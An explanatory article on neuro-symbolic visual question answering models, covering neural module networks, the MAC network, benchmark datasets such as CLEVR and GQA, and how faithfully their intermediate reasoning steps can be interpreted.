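# Neuro-symbolic models for visual question answering and how far their inference steps can be interpreted

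## What these models do and what it means to interpret their steps

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" The answer is usually one word or a number. Neuro-symbolic models for this task combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs, an older idea from symbolic computing. The model turns the question into a chain of small operations, such as finding an object, filtering by colour, following a relation or counting, and runs the chain on the image. Each operation produces an output that a person can look at, and much of the interest in these models comes from the hope that the outputs show how the model reached its answer.

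Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the free-form, open-ended version of the task in *VQA*. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot", and gathered over 760,000 questions about 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Ten other people answered each question, and a system's answer earns full marks if it matches at least three of theirs. The score depends only on the final answer, which turned out to be a weakness because a model can score well by giving common answers. Hudson and Manning (2019) point out in *GQA* that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Models that never received the image still got about half of the original questions right.

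### A question as a program

The answer to a question about a scene depends on what the parts of the question refer to. The word "red" means the same thing in "red mug", "red car" and "the thing behind the red cube". A small number of operations can therefore cover very many questions, provided that the output of one operation fits the input of the next. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) defines such operations with explicit input and output types. Its filter functions take a set of objects and return the subset with a given colour, size, material or shape. The relate function takes an object and returns everything that stands in a given spatial relation to it, logical AND intersects two sets, and exist returns "yes" if a set has any members.

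Take the question "Is there a red mug to the left of the laptop?" and a desk with a red mug on the left of a laptop and a blue mug on its right. One program for the question is:

`exist(and(filter[red](find[mug]), relate[left](find[laptop])))`

The innermost steps run first. On one branch, `find[mug]` selects both mugs and `filter[red]` keeps the red one. On the other, `find[laptop]` selects the laptop and `relate[left]` returns whatever stands to its left. The `and` step keeps the objects that both branches selected, which leaves the red mug, and `exist` returns "yes".

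The question about this desk can be answered without the whole program. The only red mug is on the left, so exist(filter[red](find[mug])) also gives "yes", and a model that ignored the laptop would still be marked correct. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest pruned program that still gives the right answer on a given image the effective question. On questions about an object's attributes, the models they tested in 2016 made more errors as the effective question grew longer, while the length of the full program made no visible difference. A correct answer is therefore rather weak evidence that every step was correct.

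### From pixels to a trainable step

The mug program would be ordinary code if its input were a tidy list of objects. But a photograph is a grid of coloured dots, so a neural network first has to convert it into features, which are vectors, often hundreds of numbers long, that summarise what each part of the picture contains. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, arranged an image's features in a 14-by-14 grid, with one vector per region. Other models start with object detection, in which a network draws a box around each likely object and supplies one vector per box. A good detector would produce three boxes for the desk.

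A step can then mark its selection with an attention map, which is a set of weights over the regions, objects or words. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, used one probability per box. Some invented numbers in that format show how the mug program might run:

| Step | Red mug | Blue mug | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[mug] | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
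| filter[red] | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| find[laptop] | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| relate[left] | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| and | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In this run filter[red] multiplies each weight from find[mug] by a redness score (0.97 for the red mug, 0.04 for the blue one, 0.05 for the laptop), and the and step multiplies the maps from the two branches. For the last step, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, give the formula

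$$\text{exist}(a_1, \dots, a_N) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - a_i)$$

which is the probability that at least one object qualifies, if one treats the weights as independent probabilities. It comes to 0.88 for the desk, a fairly confident "yes".

The formula is also differentiable, so a small change in any input produces a small, calculable change in the output. Under a rule such as "answer yes if some weight exceeds 0.5", by contrast, raising the red mug's weight from 0.88 to 0.89 changes nothing, which gives a training procedure no information about which way to adjust. Under the product formula, the slope with respect to one object's weight is the product of (1 − a) over all the other objects. That is about 1 for the red mug but only 0.12 for the blue mug, because the red mug's weight already makes the output high. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, multiplies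 such slopes backwards through the whole chain, so it can adjust every module, and the feature network too unless the designers have frozen it.

The adjustment is usually driven by end-task supervision, which means training on question-answer pairs alone. For the mug question, the training data contain only the correct answer, "yes", with no label for what find[mug] should have returned.

### CLEVR, GQA and NLVR2

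Much of the experimental work uses one of three datasets, which differ in how much they record about the steps between a question and its answer.

CLEVR, a dataset by Johnson and colleagues, contains 100,000 computer-rendered images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Software generated its roughly one million questions from 90 families of templates. Every image has a scene graph, which describes its objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and every question has a program that returns the correct answer when it runs on that graph. Johnson and colleagues kept recognition easy so that errors would point to faulty reasoning. They also warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well there and fail on real pictures.

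Hudson and Manning built GQA to apply the same setup to photographs. It has 113,000 images with scene graphs and 22 million generated questions, each with its program. A balanced subset of 1.7 million questions makes guessing much less effective. A typical question is "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?", which is close in form to the one about the mug. In 2019 a model that received only the question scored 42.1%, strong VQA models scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%.

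*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2, in which people also wrote the language. Each of its 107,292 examples pairs a sentence with two photographs, and the task is to decide whether the sentence is true of them. One sentence states that the left image has more birds than the right. Crowd workers received four pairs of similar images and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two, so the truth value cannot be determined from the sentence alone. NLVR2 did not include programs, so Subramanian and colleagues had to use a separately collected set.

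### Four questions about a step

Suppose a reader is looking at the attention maps from a run of the mug program. Calling a step interpretable could mean that it is readable, that it helps the reader predict the model's behaviour, that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, or that its concepts match their names.

Readability is the easiest of these to check, because one can ask people. The closest technical term is plausibility, which is how sensible and clear an explanation looks to a person. (GQA has a metric of the same name, but it scores answers.) For example, an attention map that highlights a mug under the label find[mug] is plausible. But people's approval may be weak evidence that an explanation is useful. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed students explanations of text and tabular classifiers, and the students' ratings of quality did not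 predict how much the explanations helped them.

Hase and Bansal defined help as simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output on new inputs. In their forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In their counterfactual test, people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output after the input is changed. In VQA, that change could be replacing a red mug with a green one. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had already run a similar test on a VQA model in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*. People new to the model guessed its exact answer 21% of the time, and 51% of the time after fifty practice rounds with feedback. Attention maps made no statistically significant difference, with or without the practice. The model had attention but no program, and the study used only seven different questions, so the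 result is more a caution about attention maps than a conclusion about modular steps.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a system highlighted random content words when its answer was right and random punctuation when its answer was wrong, users would learn to tell good answers from bad, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system produced them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites a contrasting view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness.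 Jacovi and Goldberg's example seems a good reason to keep the two separate, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate dimensions.

The mug program can be readable and still unfaithful to the computation. Suppose find[mug] returns 0.92 for the red mug and 0.04 for the blue one, which are the scores filter[red] should have produced, and filter[red] passes them on unchanged. Both maps look right, since the object they highlight is a mug and is red. The later steps receive the same scores as before, so the answer and the training error are also the same. But find[mug] now tests for colour and filter[red] does nothing, so a reader who takes the program as an account of the computation is wrong about both steps. If find[mug] behaved the same way on a question like "How many mugs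 are there?", the count would come out near one, revealing the mistake. Unless the training data contain enough questions of that sort, end-task supervision does not favour the intended division of work between the steps.

Subramanian and colleagues found a case of this kind in a trained model. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the model correctly answered false, although its find[dogs] step had missed one of the dogs, because a single module was doing both the finding and the filtering. They proposed measuring module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output matches what its named operation should return. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that claims of interpretability by design need testing, and that the result should be expressed as a degree, since no explanation captures a model completely.

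Readable labels can also mislead in image classification. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that appear to recognise a strawberry by listed attributes such as "red". When they removed the class name from the prompts, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%, so the attributes supplied little of the evidence even though they looked like a sensible explanation.

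A model could also run the mug program exactly as written, with a separate colour test in the right place, and still go wrong because its "red" test actually detects glossiness. If all the red objects in the training images were glossy and nothing else was, its answers about those images would all be correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term reasoning shortcut for a solution that reaches correct answers through concepts without their intended meaning. In such a model, the program describes the order of operations correctly but mislabels one of them. On a matt red mug, a comparison with human annotations would mark the filter output as wrong, just as it would mark the find output as wrong in the collapsed program. A low score therefore does not, by itself, show which kind of failure has occurred.

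### Entanglement

Both failures happen more easily when the steps work on learned perceptual features that have no fixed meaning, so that errors and work can shift between perception and reasoning. Amizadeh and colleagues regard this condition, called entanglement, as usual in neuro-symbolic models. Suppose each object is described by two numbers, the first for mug shape and the second for redness. The red mug is then (1, 1), the blue mug (1, 0) and the laptop (0, 0). The step find[mug] scores an object by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in a learned vector for "mug" and adding the results. If that vector is (1, 0), both mugs score 1. But if most mugs in the training images were red, the learned vector might be (0.5, 0.5), and then the red mug scores 1 and the blue mug 0.5, because the vector for "mug" also encodes redness. In this example, anyone can see that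 from the vector's second number. A real feature vector has hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and the person inspecting the model sees only the resulting attention map.

Early VQA models did mix colour and shape in roughly this way. Johnson and colleagues trained models on CLEVR images in which cubes and cylinders had separate sets of colours, then tested them on images with the sets swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the accuracy of a model with spatial attention dropped from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which had kept all eight colours, stayed about the same.

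Current vision networks still mix information about an object's colour with information about what kind of object it is. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey and trained a linear classifier to predict each object's typical colour from the network's features. On kinds of object not seen in training, the classifier was right up to 48% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour. The features of a grey banana therefore tend to encode "yellow". Chen and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily use information that can be read from its features. Still, a module that filters by colour may give a high score for "yellow" because of the kind of object in the picture, even when nothing in the picture is yellow.

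## Neural module networks

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, proposed building such programs from learned parts. A neural module network (NMN) has a set of small networks, called modules, and connects some of them into a new network for each question, whereas most VQA models of the time passed every question through one fixed network. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" share the module that locates dogs but use different modules to produce the answer, so training on either question improves the dog module for both.

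### The original design

Andreas and colleagues derive the layout from the output of the Stanford Parser, an off-the-shelf program that marks the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence. They keep the words most closely connected to the question word and drop words such as "the". "What color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`, and a question asking whether any circle lies beside a square becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`. Each expression is a tree, which fixed rules turn into a layout. Each leaf becomes an attend module. A node between the leaves and the root becomes re-attend if it has one input and combine if it has two. The root becomes measure for a yes/no question and classify for any other question.

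In the table below, $x_k$ is the feature vector of image region $k$, and $v_c$ is a vector that the model learns for the word $c$.

| Module | Input | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend[c] | image | attention map | $v_c \cdot x_k$ for each region $k$ |
| re-attend[c] | attention map | attention map | two fully connected layers, with 32 numbers in between |
| combine[c] | two attention maps | attention map | a learned merger of the two maps |
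| classify[c] | image, attention map | probabilities of answers | average of the $x_k$, weighted by the map, then a fully connected layer |
| measure[c] | attention map | probabilities of answers | a learned function of the map alone |

(In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.) The conference version, *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), has the same structure, but its module names are closer to those in the mug program. In lecture slides on *Neural Module Networks*, Feng lists the modules as find, transform, combine, describe and measure, and says that describe, formerly called classify, computes the weighted average shown in the table.

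For the question "Is there a red mug to the left of the laptop?", the rules allow this layout:

`measure[is](combine[and](combine[and](attend[red], attend[mug]), re-attend[left](attend[laptop])))`

The desk can be divided into three regions, which contain, from left to right, the red mug, the laptop and the blue mug. If each feature vector has three numbers, for mug shape, redness and laptop shape, the regions are (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). If the learned vector for "mug" is (1, 0, 0), attend[mug] gives the regions the scores 1, 0, 1. With (0, 1, 0) for "red", attend[red] gives 1, 0, 0, and with (0, 0, 1) for "laptop", attend[laptop] gives 0, 1, 0. The re-attend[left] module receives only this last map, without the image. It can set each region's score to the sum of the scores on its right, which turns 0, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 0. The inner combine[and] merges the maps for "red" and "mug"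 into 1, 0, 0. The outer combine[and] merges that result with the map from re-attend[left], which has its peak in the same region, and measure[is] converts a map with one clear peak into "yes". The program has no filter step, because attend[red] scores the whole image and combine[and] narrows the selection.

The modules have to learn these behaviours in training. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience" because attend[mug] starts with no connection to mugs, and combine[and] could learn a union as easily as an intersection. Backpropagation from the correct answer adjusts all the modules in a question's network together. Modules with the same name share weights, and on the VQA dataset 1,995 modules appeared in 66,549 different layouts. Andreas and colleagues expected this sharing to push each module towards the function its label describes.

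They tested longer chains of modules on SHAPES, a dataset they made for the purpose, with 244 yes/no questions such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The NMN answered 90.6% correctly. A conventional network that received both image and question answered 65.3% correctly, only slightly better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). In the example they showed, the colour detectors and the "above" module behaved as their names suggest, and they concluded that joint training had divided the work correctly among the modules.

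On photographs, the modules gave a less complete account of how the model reached its answer. The layouts that worked best there had at most four modules and no re-attend, so the words "to the left of" in the mug question would have had no step of their own. The full model also included an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the question word by word, which predicted an answer without the modules, so even a perfect account of the modules would not have fully explained the answer. Andreas and colleagues added the LSTM because the parser reduces both "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to `what(fly)`, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites", and because "brown" is a sensible guess for the colour of a bear when the image is unclear. The modules alone scored 42.7% on VQA, less than the 48.8% of an LSTM that received no image, and the full model scored 54.8%.

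### Learning to choose the layout

A module cannot carry out a step that the parser omitted. Andreas and colleagues inspected fifty parses and found that the parser usually handled questions about simple properties, but it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to `be(people, likely)`, which leaves out the work day. The next design therefore let the model choose among several layouts.

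*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) describes a dynamic neural module network, in which the parser supplies only fragments of a layout. If we ignore the adjective, the mug question yields `find[mug]` and `relate[left](find[laptop])`. Each candidate layout uses one of these fragments or joins both with `and`, with an answering module on top. A small network scores every candidate against the question and converts the scores into probabilities.

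The modules changed too. In slightly simplified notation, with $h_k$ for the incoming attention weight of region $k$ and σ for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the two that search the image are

$$\text{find}[c]_k = \text{softmax}_k\big(a \cdot \sigma(Bv_c + Cx_k + d)\big)$$

$$\text{relate}[c](h)_k = \text{softmax}_k\big(a \cdot \sigma(Bv_c + Cx_k + D\textstyle\sum_j h_j x_j + e)\big)$$

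The other letters are learned weights, and softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. The find module compares each region with the word. The relate module does the same but also uses the average features of whatever the previous step selected, here the laptop. The remaining modules are simpler. The "and" module multiplies its input maps, the "exists" module bases its answer on the largest weight in its map, and the "describe" module computes an answer from the weighted average of the features.

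Choosing a layout is an all-or-nothing decision, so backpropagation cannot pass through it. Andreas and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning in which the model samples one layout $l$ for the question $q$, runs it on the image $I$, and adjusts the layout scorer in the direction

$$\nabla \log p(l \mid q) \cdot \log p(y \mid l, I)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The second factor is a penalty. It is about −0.1 if the assembled network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about −2.3 if it gave it 0.1, so layouts that lead to bad answers lose probability faster. Nothing in the training data specifies the right layout. The gain on VQA was small, 59.4% against 58.7% for an NMN with fixed layouts, and for photographs the model again worked best with simple layouts, made of find, and and describe alone.

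The parser was nearly useless on CLEVR, whose questions are much longer. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, ran the 2016 code on random CLEVR questions. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" none of the fragments included the cylinder, and for "The tiny cube has what color?" the parser returned a default that ignores the question's structure.

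Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, dispensed with the parser at test time. In their end-to-end module network (N2NMN), a recurrent network called the layout policy receives the question and produces module names one by one, with each module's inputs before the module itself. The mug question could become find, filter, find, relocate, and, exist. Along with each name the policy produces a set of weights over the words of the question, and the module receives the correspondingly weighted sum of word vectors, $t$. A single find module therefore serves for mugs, laptops and everything else, depending on the words it receives. The main modules are these:

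| Module | Input maps | Output | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| find | none | attention map | $\text{conv}_2(\text{conv}_1(x) \odot Wt)$ |
| relocate | $a$ | attention map | $\text{conv}_2(\text{conv}_1(x) \odot W_1 s(a) \odot W_2 t)$ |
| and | $a_1$, $a_2$ | attention map | $\min(a_1, a_2)$ |
| or | $a_1$, $a_2$ | attention map | $\max(a_1, a_2)$ |
| filter | $a$ | attention map | $\min(a, \text{find})$ |
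| exist, count | $a$ | answer scores | $W^\top \text{vec}(a)$ |
| describe | $a$ | answer scores | $W_1^\top (W_2 s(a) \odot W_3 t)$ |
| compare | $a_1$, $a_2$ | answer scores | $W_1^\top (W_2 s(a_1) \odot W_3 s(a_2) \odot W_4 t)$ |

Here conv is a convolution, which applies the same learned weights at every position, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The term $s(a)$ is the sum of the image features weighted by the map, and vec(a) lists the map's weights together with their maximum and minimum. Three other modules compare quantities from two maps without using the image features. The and module, which Andreas and colleagues trained in 2015, now takes the minimum of the two maps' weights in each region and has nothing to learn. The filter module also adds no new network. To filter for "red", it runs find on that word and takes the smaller of find's weight and the input map's weight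 in each region.

Training minimises the expected error of the answer over the layouts that the policy might choose, with backpropagation for the modules and reinforcement learning for the policy's choice. This search is difficult at first because neither the layouts nor the modules are any good yet. Hu and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules to convert CLEVR's own programs into expert layouts, and began by training the policy to imitate them. Imitation alone gave 78.9% accuracy on CLEVR, and then letting the policy explore other layouts raised this to 83.7%. In one example, exploration added a filter step that removed attention from empty background before a comparison, and the answer became correct.

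### Feature maps in place of attention maps

Johnson and colleagues gave up the specialised modules. Their model, usually called PG+EE, has a program generator, a recurrent network that translates the question into a program, and an execution engine, which assembles one module for each function in the program. All the modules with one input have the same form,

$$m(h) = \text{ReLU}\big(h + \text{conv}_2(\text{ReLU}(\text{conv}_1(h)))\big)$$

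where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Modules with two inputs first merge them and then do much the same. So the module that filters for red and the one that moves to the left differ only in their learned weights. With program labels for all of the roughly 700,000 training questions, PG+EE reached 96.9% on CLEVR, above the 92.6% that Johnson and colleagues give for people.

The input $h$ and the output $m(h)$ are feature maps, with 128 numbers for each of 196 image regions, or 25,088 in all. An attention map on the same grid has 196. Feature maps are harder to interpret partly because they are larger, but also because of what they must contain. After the first step, a PG+EE module has access to the image only through the map it receives, so each map must contain everything that later steps will need. If the question asks for the colour of the cube, the output of the step that finds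 cubes must still include colours. A reader therefore cannot treat that output as a selection of objects. The answer loss also gives none of the 128 channels a fixed meaning, since renumbering the channels throughout the model would leave every answer unchanged.

To see what the modules were doing, Johnson and colleagues computed how sensitive the answer scores were to each position in the final feature map and drew the result as a heat map. They did this for a series of questions, each with one more module than the last. The bright areas fell on the right objects, and swapping a single module, such as "left" for "right", changed both the heat map and the answer. From this they concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions". The swaps are good evidence that the program controls the computation, but weaker evidence about any single step, because this kind of heat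 map reflects everything between the feature map and the answer.

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, showed how misleading this can be. They drew the same kind of heat map for an intermediate step that should have selected a brown cylinder. The highlighted areas were unreliable and changed when the later module identified the object's size instead of its colour. The step's output could not have changed, because it depends only on earlier modules.

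### Back to attention masks

Mascharka and colleagues built the Transparency by Design network (TbD), which keeps the program generator and list of operations from PG+EE but changes the modules. Every step that selects part of the image now passes on an attention mask, with one number between 0 and 1 per region. Most modules also receive the image features directly, so the mask only has to mark a selection and doesn't need to encode colours or shapes.

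An Attention module multiplies the features by the incoming mask, applies two convolutions, and reduces the result to a new mask. And and Or are fixed operations that take the minimum and maximum of two masks. A Relate module has to move attention from one side of the image to the other, so its convolutions sample positions at growing distances until they cover the whole grid. A Same module handles phrases like "the same color as the small cube". It multiplies the feature vector at the peak of the mask with the vectors at all other positions and turns the products into a mask of matching objects. For the mug question, two Attention modules would pick out the red mug, a third would find the laptop, Relate[left] would shift the mask, and And would take the overlap.

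The 2016 design used softmax, which makes the weights in a map add up to one. With one mug on the desk, find[mug] could give it a weight of 1, but with two identical mugs each would get half. Mascharka and colleagues point out this dependence on the rest of the scene and compute each weight separately, so a second mug does not lower the weight of the first.

The last step of a TbD program is less open to inspection. Query modules, which determine attributes, counts and whether anything matches a description, produce feature maps, as do the modules that compare two attributes. Mascharka and colleagues see no problem in this, because an idea like "what shape" has no location to highlight. But query modules also work out counts and yes-or-no answers this way, using the image features as well as the mask, and a reader can inspect only the mask.

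They also proposed measuring the precision and recall of the Attention modules. They generated 1,000 new CLEVR images with 10,000 questions and checked whether the centre of mass of each area a module attended to fell on an object it should have selected. Precision is the share of attended areas that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the module found.

| TbD version | Recall | Precision | CLEVR accuracy |
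|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| with a penalty on attention | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
| with the penalty and a finer image grid | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

The original version answered almost every question correctly, although more than half of the areas it attended to were wrong. Most of the errors were faint patches of attention on the empty background; on objects alone, precision was 0.95. The Query modules could ignore these patches because there was nothing there to describe, so the patches never caused a wrong answer and training never removed them. Mascharka and colleagues added a small penalty on total attention, which more than doubled precision and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The finer grid, 28 by 28 instead of 14 by 14, then helped with objects that stand close together and raised all three figures.

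A precision of 0.98 is strong, but the test is fairly lenient, because a mask that spills evenly over the edges of an object still has its centre in the right place. The figures also cover only the Attention modules, which Mascharka and colleagues describe as the simplest. For the Relate and Same modules, they present example images instead.

### The price in program labels

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model with soft layouts that could work without expert layouts. The paper also compared the three CLEVR models with and without expert layouts.

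| Model | What selection steps pass on | Accuracy with expert layouts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN (2017) | attention maps | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| PG+EE (2017) | feature maps | 96.9% | did not converge |
| TbD (2018) | attention masks | 99.1% | not supported |

Without expert layouts in training, N2NMN scored 69.0% overall, only half a point above a standard attention model without modules, and its accuracy varied by question type. On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as "Are they the same size?", it scored between 49% and 54%, which is about chance. With expert layouts and exploration, it scored between 83% and 93% on these questions.

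Johnson and colleagues explain why the program generator and execution engine are hard to train together. The generator would have to produce the right program before the functions in it mean anything, and the engine would have to learn from programs that may not match the question. A small number of labeled programs is enough to overcome this problem. When the team trained the generator on 18,000 programs and everything else on answers, PG+EE reached 95.4% accuracy, and with 9,000 programs it still reached 88.6%. CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so the generator had seen at most 4% of them. TbD, by contrast, used the correct program for every training question.

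*A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists the need for supervised layouts as a general limitation of neural module networks. This limitation applies to the CLEVR models. The 2015 and 2016 designs learned from answers alone, but only because a parser trained on annotated sentences supplied the structure.

Better module design explains only part of the rise from 83.7% to 99.1%. PG+EE and TbD also started from a stronger image network than N2NMN, and they have separate modules for finding a colour and finding a shape, which require more detailed labels. By 2018, FiLM and MAC had reached 97.6% and 98.9% on CLEVR without modules or program labels, so interpretability was a large part of the case for modules.

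### What the answer loss leaves open

The case for calling neural module networks interpretable is that the program lists the steps, each module has a name and a narrow job, and one can inspect the output it passes on. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that with N2NMN "one can explicitly see the underlying reasoning procedure". Mascharka and colleagues made a similar claim for every stage of TbD. Both claims assume that each module does the job it is named for, for example that find[mug] finds mugs.

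Training does not check this. For a question $q$ about an image $I$ with the correct answer $y$, the loss for a given layout is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p(y \mid q, I; \theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights in the model. No term compares the output of find[mug] with the actual mugs. Expert layouts do not help, because they determine which modules run and in what order but not what the modules compute.

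This loss permits the collapsed mug program, in which find[mug] also did the colour test. It also permits the two find modules to swap roles. If the learned vectors for "mug" and "red" in the three-region desk example had been swapped, the two maps would trade places, and combine[and] would still merge them into the same result. The same is true in N2NMN, where filter takes the minimum of the two maps, so their order makes no difference.

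Weight sharing is the best reply, because the same attend[red] module has to work in other questions too. "Is there a red book?" would expose the swap, just as a question about the number of mugs would expose the collapsed program. This constraint probably explains much of the sensible behaviour in the published examples, but its strength depends on how varied the training questions and images are. Johnson and colleagues note that if a model never sees a red cube, nothing in training pushes it to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape. Mascharka and colleagues found the corresponding fault in TbD on the CLEVR images that use separate colours for cubes and cylinders. The module for cubes did not attend to a cyan cube, because all the cubes in training had been grey, blue, brown or yellow.

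When the questions are varied enough, a module may also do something different from what its name describes. In one of N2NMN's published examples, a find module meant to locate a red metallic object also used the word "right" from the question. Hu and colleagues suggest that the module used the word to focus on the left half of the image, since the next step would search to the right of whatever it found. This can reduce errors, but it means that the module returned something other than "all red metallic things" and that its output depended on a later step. In the mug program, a find[laptop] that used the word "left" might overlook a laptop at the left edge of the desk, and a reader who saw the map would wrongly conclude that the model could not recognise that laptop.

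The designers acknowledged this openly. In a footnote to the 2016 paper on dynamic networks, they warned that "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown", and Hu and colleagues wrote of their modules in 2017 that "we do not restrict its behavior during training". Even so, the 2025 survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* still credits modular networks with step-by-step interpretability and intermediate states that people can audit. Until 2018, the audits consisted of selected images and TbD's centre-of-mass measure. That year Hu and colleagues showed the steps to people, having found no earlier study that did so, and in 2020 Subramanian and colleagues compared module outputs with human annotations.

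## The MAC network

The strongest module networks on CLEVR learned from program labels and used a library of operations that their designers had fixed in advance. Hudson and Manning designed the MAC network (short for memory, attention and composition) in 2018 to need neither. It runs a single general-purpose cell several times in a row, twelve in the version behind its main results. What the cell does at each step depends on which words of the question it attends to, not on a preassigned operation such as find or filter. The model learns this from question-answer pairs alone.

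### Inside the cell

Before the first step, a bidirectional LSTM encodes the question as a vector $z_s$ for each word $s$ and a vector $q$ for the whole question. The image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of feature vectors $x_k$. Each MAC cell then updates two 512-dimensional vectors. The control $c_i$ represents the operation at step $i$, and the memory $m_i$ holds the intermediate result.

The equations below follow Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018), in *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*, with simpler symbols and without the constant terms. Capital letters are learned matrices, $a$, $b$, $d$ and $e$ are learned vectors, and square brackets join two vectors into one. The control unit chooses the words:

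$$q_i = U_i\,q, \qquad u_i = W_1[c_{i-1}, q_i]$$

$$\alpha_{is} = \text{softmax}_s\big(a \cdot (u_i \odot z_s)\big), \qquad c_i = \sum_s \alpha_{is}\, z_s$$

The matrix $U_i$ differs from step to step, so the same cell can attend to different words. These formulas take input only from the question, so for a given question the model attends to the same words in the same order whatever the image contains. Kim and Lee (2019) point out in *Learning Dynamics of Attention* that the official code leaves out $c_{i-1}$. In that version, a step's choice of words does not depend on the previous operation.

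The read unit then retrieves something from the image:

$$I_{ik} = (W_2\, m_{i-1}) \odot (W_3\, x_k), \qquad I'_{ik} = W_4[I_{ik}, x_k]$$

$$\beta_{ik} = \text{softmax}_k\big(b \cdot (c_i \odot I'_{ik})\big), \qquad r_i = \sum_k \beta_{ik}\, x_k$$

The product $I_{ik}$ relates each region to the previous result. Concatenating $x_k$ with this product lets the unit find things unrelated to that result, as it must at the first step. The weights $\beta_{ik}$ form the attention map over the image, and $r_i$ is the average of the region features weighted by that map.

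In the basic cell, the write unit is a single linear step, $m_i = W_5[r_i, m_{i-1}]$. Hudson and Manning offer two optional additions. With self-attention, the cell can also draw on memories from earlier steps, which helps with questions whose programs branch. It compares the current control with the earlier ones and mixes the earlier memories accordingly:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(d \cdot (c_i \odot c_j)\big), \qquad m'_i = W_6 \sum_{j<i} \gamma_{ij}\, m_j + W_7 W_5[r_i, m_{i-1}]$$

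The memory gate lets the model skip a step that an easy question doesn't need:

$$g_i = \text{sigmoid}(e \cdot c_i), \qquad m_i = g_i\, m_{i-1} + (1 - g_i)\, m'_i$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When $g_i$ is close to 1, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. After the last of the $p$ steps, a small two-layer network takes $[q, m_p]$ as input and chooses one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers.

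### The mug question in three steps

For the question "Is there a red mug to the left of the laptop?", a MAC network with three cells might produce the following weights. The numbers are invented, and the desk again has three regions.

| Step | Words with most weight | Red mug | Laptop | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "laptop" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 2 | "red", "mug", "left" | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
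| 3 | "is", "there" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At step 1 the memory is a learned starting vector, the same for every question, so the read unit finds the laptop from the laptop's features alone. The memory $m_1$ then contains mostly those features. At step 2 the read unit compares every region with $m_1$, using the control for "red", "mug" and "left". It applies the same formula to every region and doesn't use coordinates, so it can pick out what lies to the left only if the feature vectors contain information about position. Step 3 leaves the attention on the red mug, and the classifier uses the final memory and the question to output "yes".

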